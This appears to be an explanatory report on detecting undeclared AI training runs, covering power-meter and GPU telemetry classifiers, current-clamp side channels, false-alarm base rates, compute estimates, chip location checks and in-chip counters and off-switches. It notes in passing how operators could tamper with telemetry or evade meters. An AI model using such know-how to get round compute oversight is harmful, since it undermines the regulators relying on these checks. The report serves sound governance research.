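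The steps in a real training run vary in length because each one waits for the slowest chip. One overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. The detector therefore uses a method borrowed from sonar for following a faint tone that changes pitch. It divides each recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power swings at each rate between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for a strong swing that continues from piece to piece without its rate changing too abruptly.

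When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector caught at least 96% of runs, even at the largest drift tested. A simpler test, which looks for one fixed rhythm, caught 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs with moderate drift. The new detector caught all the runs with moderate drift.

A basic meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, because the readings were too far apart to follow a cycle that lasts about a second.

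The team used simulated data because companies don't share power measurements of whole data centres. The training half of the simulation follows published measurements, and may be conservative if *EasyRider* is right about the size of the drops. The team designed the inference half themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. The false-alarm rate depends on that half, so it is the less reliable of the two main results. It is also based on few cases, since 1% of 200 recordings is only two.

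### Measurements on real chips

Rahman and Tajdari had already used real hardware in June for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Nvidia's chips continuously report figures about their own condition, known as telemetry. The pair read nine of these figures once a second, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a Blackwell chip for data centres. The workloads included training, inference, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

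They then built a classifier in which 400 decision trees vote on whether a chip is training a model. It correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second stretches from runs that weren't in its training data. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Accuracy also stayed above 99% for undisguised workloads on a GPU model they had left out of the classifier's training data, so a regulator might not have to rebuild it for every new chip. But versions trained on data from a single consumer card often did worse than random guessing on data-centre chips.

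Training on several chips at once was especially easy to recognise, partly because of the traffic it creates between them. But the largest test used eight chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The October study covers a whole data centre, but only in simulation. Neither result shows how well detection would work at a site like Colossus.

Telemetry comes from software on the monitored machine, so whoever controls the machine could tamper with the readings. This matters little to a cloud provider monitoring its customers, because they don't control the provider's systems. A regulator monitoring a company in the company's own data centre would need chips that protect the readings from tampering and sign them before sending them out. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft agreement would depend on such monitoring, but the pair released the classifier and invited other researchers to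 try to defeat it.

An inspector could also measure a chip's current directly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested this with a coil clamped around the power cables of one H200 while it ran 17 open-weight models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. From five seconds of measurements, a classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't encountered. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power while the chip updated the model's parameters, which never happens in inference. The inspector owns the coil, so the operator's software can't alter its readings, but somebody has to install and protect it.

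In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of coil to check whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared. The detector learned only from recordings of declared work (a small language model processing requests, or an idle chip), so it needed no examples of training. It caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the inspector must first record every kind of permitted work, preferably over several days, because a reference recorded in one session led to false alarms on 29% of the same work on other days.

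### What an alarm is worth

These error rates look low, but most alarms would still be false if undeclared training were rare. Suppose inspectors check 100,000 workloads, of which one in a thousand is undeclared training. At the rates from the October simulation, they catch 96 of the 100 undeclared runs. They also get a false alarm from 1% of the other 99,900 workloads, which makes 999. Only 96 of the 1,095 alarms, or about 9%, are real. In general:

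share of alarms that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of workloads that are undeclared training, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the detector's false-alarm rate. In the table, p is always one in a thousand.

| Check | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter, five minutes | 96% | 1% | 9% |
| Chip telemetry, 30 seconds | 98.9% | 3.06% | 3% |
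| Power meter, one day | nearly all | 0.15% | 40% |
| Meter and telemetry both in alarm | 95% | 0.03% | 76% at best |

In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97% of the classifier's alarms were real, because more than half of their runs were training. In the example, only 3% of the same classifier's alarms would be real. The share also rises if inspectors have good reason to suspect a site. If one workload in ten there were undeclared training, about 91% of the alarms from a single five-minute check would be real.

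Repeated checks help because chance errors seldom repeat. A day contains 288 five-minute checks, of which a compliant data centre would trigger about three and an unconcealed training run around 276 or more. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence over a whole day before raising an alarm, and only three of 2,000 simulated compliant sites set it off.

A second signal can help even more. The figure in the last row of the table applies if an inspector acts only when the meter and the telemetry both indicate training, and if their errors are unrelated. The real figure would be lower because telemetry includes power draw, so the same innocent job could mislead both.

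Some errors repeat, so watching for longer doesn't help. A company that runs millions of documents through a finished model may process them in equal batches, with a rhythm much like that of training. Other programs with a regular cycle can also trigger the meter, as can the chips' own power management, which produced a swing of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second on a single A100. An inspector would need another kind of evidence to rule these out, such as the operator's records or a visit.

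The Malaysian data centre's customer could also set off the alarm without breaking its contract, because recommender systems need training too. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation.

Detection is also less reliable when the operator does not cooperate, or when training runs on hardware in many places and no single meter covers much of it.

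### How large is the run?

To enforce a threshold, an inspector has to know how much computation took place as well as recognise training, because a ten-minute fine-tuning job and a frontier run are both training. Power readings are a poor guide to the amount of computation because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the precision of the numbers and where they are in memory.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared computation inspectors could not rule out using power readings alone. In the worst case on A100 chips, it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, a figure that can exceed 100% because chips work faster at lower precision. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and the operator accepted further restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

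On a large cluster, even 5.9% is a lot of computation. At peak speed, 300,000 H100s could perform 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If the A100 result also held for H100s, inspectors could miss 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

A training detector also wouldn't flag a company running millions of copies of a dangerous model, because that is inference. To find out what the copies were doing, somebody would have to examine users' requests and the model's answers. Ansari points out that checking individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does.

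### Satellites, location checks and limits built into chips

The table lists the main options, with their readiness according to Ansari's April 2026 review of hardware controls. "Near-term" means a method needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Method | Readiness | What it reveals about a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Heat images and electricity records | Usable now to find large sites | Little beyond the size of the site |
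| Classifying workloads | Usable now if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term | When it trains models and on how many chips |
| Inspection visits | Usable now | Potentially anything on the premises |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Where the chips are |
| Proof from a protected area of the chip | Needs research | Only the facts it has agreed to prove |
| Tamper-proof counters in chips | Needs research | How much computation it has done |
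| Off-switches in chips | Needs research | Whether it has a valid licence |

Infrared images from satellites can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, and electricity records can confirm its size, but neither shows what the chips are computing. Small sites are also easy to miss. BLOOM, an open language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, which is less than two modern racks of AI chips draw.

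Grid data can reveal something that satellites can't. In Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, the aim was to find training jobs that span several data centres, using the power readings that grid operators already collect once a second. These readings are too slow for the October detector, but the team looked for longer surges of 10 to 30 seconds that appear at several substations together. If every pair of N substations is equally correlated, their index is

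synchronisation = (1 + (N − 1) × correlation) ÷ N

For three substations, the measure is one third when they vary independently and 1 when they move in perfect step. The method also shows which substations are moving together. It worked on a simulated grid with three AI data centres, and it is meant to warn grid operators of sudden surges, not to enforce rules on AI.

Network monitoring across a whole cluster is at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves the cluster, so that countries could verify an agreement without having to trust the same processor.

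Location checks use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the answer:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen. A slower response indicates little about the chip's location, because ordinary networks add delays. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls.

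The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some way of tracking advanced chips, whether by inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. Senators were then considering the bill for inclusion in the yearly defence act.

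Tracking could expose smugglers who move chips to China, but not remote rentals, in which the chip stays where it is.

Controls inside chips would make it possible to answer more of these questions, but they will take years. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to withstand tampering. In one proposal, each chip would carry up to 10,000 small security circuits that count down an allowance and stop the chip unless an authority renews its licence. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have such controls. If work had started in April 2026, enough chips would have them between late 2031 and 2034.

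Customers might prefer a protected area inside the chip that can prove a fact about a job, such as its total computation, without revealing the model or data. The H100 has such an area, but according to Ansari it can't yet cover a job that runs on many chips, as frontier training does.

Off-switches also raise political objections, because whoever issues the licences could disable another country's chips. Ansari mentions proposals to require the consent of several governments, but nobody has worked one out in detail.

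### What monitoring would cost a university cluster

Most universities have too few chips to need technical monitoring under the current US thresholds. If all 1,552 of the University of Florida's GPUs were as fast as an H100 and ran constantly at peak 16-bit speed, they would still need about two years to reach 10^26 FLOP. An inventory of the chips is enough to show this. But MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

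Telemetry would be the cheapest method for a cluster of 64 H100s, because the chips already produce the readings and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the work. At nine readings a second from each chip, the cluster would produce 50 million numbers a day, which any laptop can store. Kimpson's coil took about 200,000 samples a second. At two bytes per sample, 64 coils would produce 2.2 terabytes a day, and the university would have to buy the coils and the electronics to read them. One meter for the whole room would be simpler, but it would pick up many unrelated jobs at once, whereas a single job dominated the simulated data centre.

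Telemetry shows when a group is working and how large its jobs are, but contains no code, research data or model parameters. A company paying for confidential research may still not want outsiders to know the timing and size of the jobs. More frequent measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the structure and parameters of neural networks from physical signals. A university that handles patient records or industrial secrets would therefore do better to take infrequent readings and keep them on campus unless an inspector has a reason to ask for them.

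Dealing with false alarms could easily cost more than the equipment. Kimpson's method requires every permitted job to be recorded beforehand, which nobody could do because researchers change their programs all the time. His detector's alarm was on 99.8% of the time while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Even on declared work, there was one alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 64 chips would produce about 175 alarms a day, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

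Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would suit a university better, because it ignores most work that isn't training. If its error rate of 3.06% applied to whole jobs, 200 non-training jobs a day would produce about six false alarms. But academics also legally train models every day, and nearly all of those jobs would trigger it too. Staff could explain most alarms from the cluster's job records, which typically show who started each job, how long it ran and how many chips it used. Like a cloud provider's billing records, they also show the most computation any training run could have used, so an inspector who trusted them might not need a monitor.
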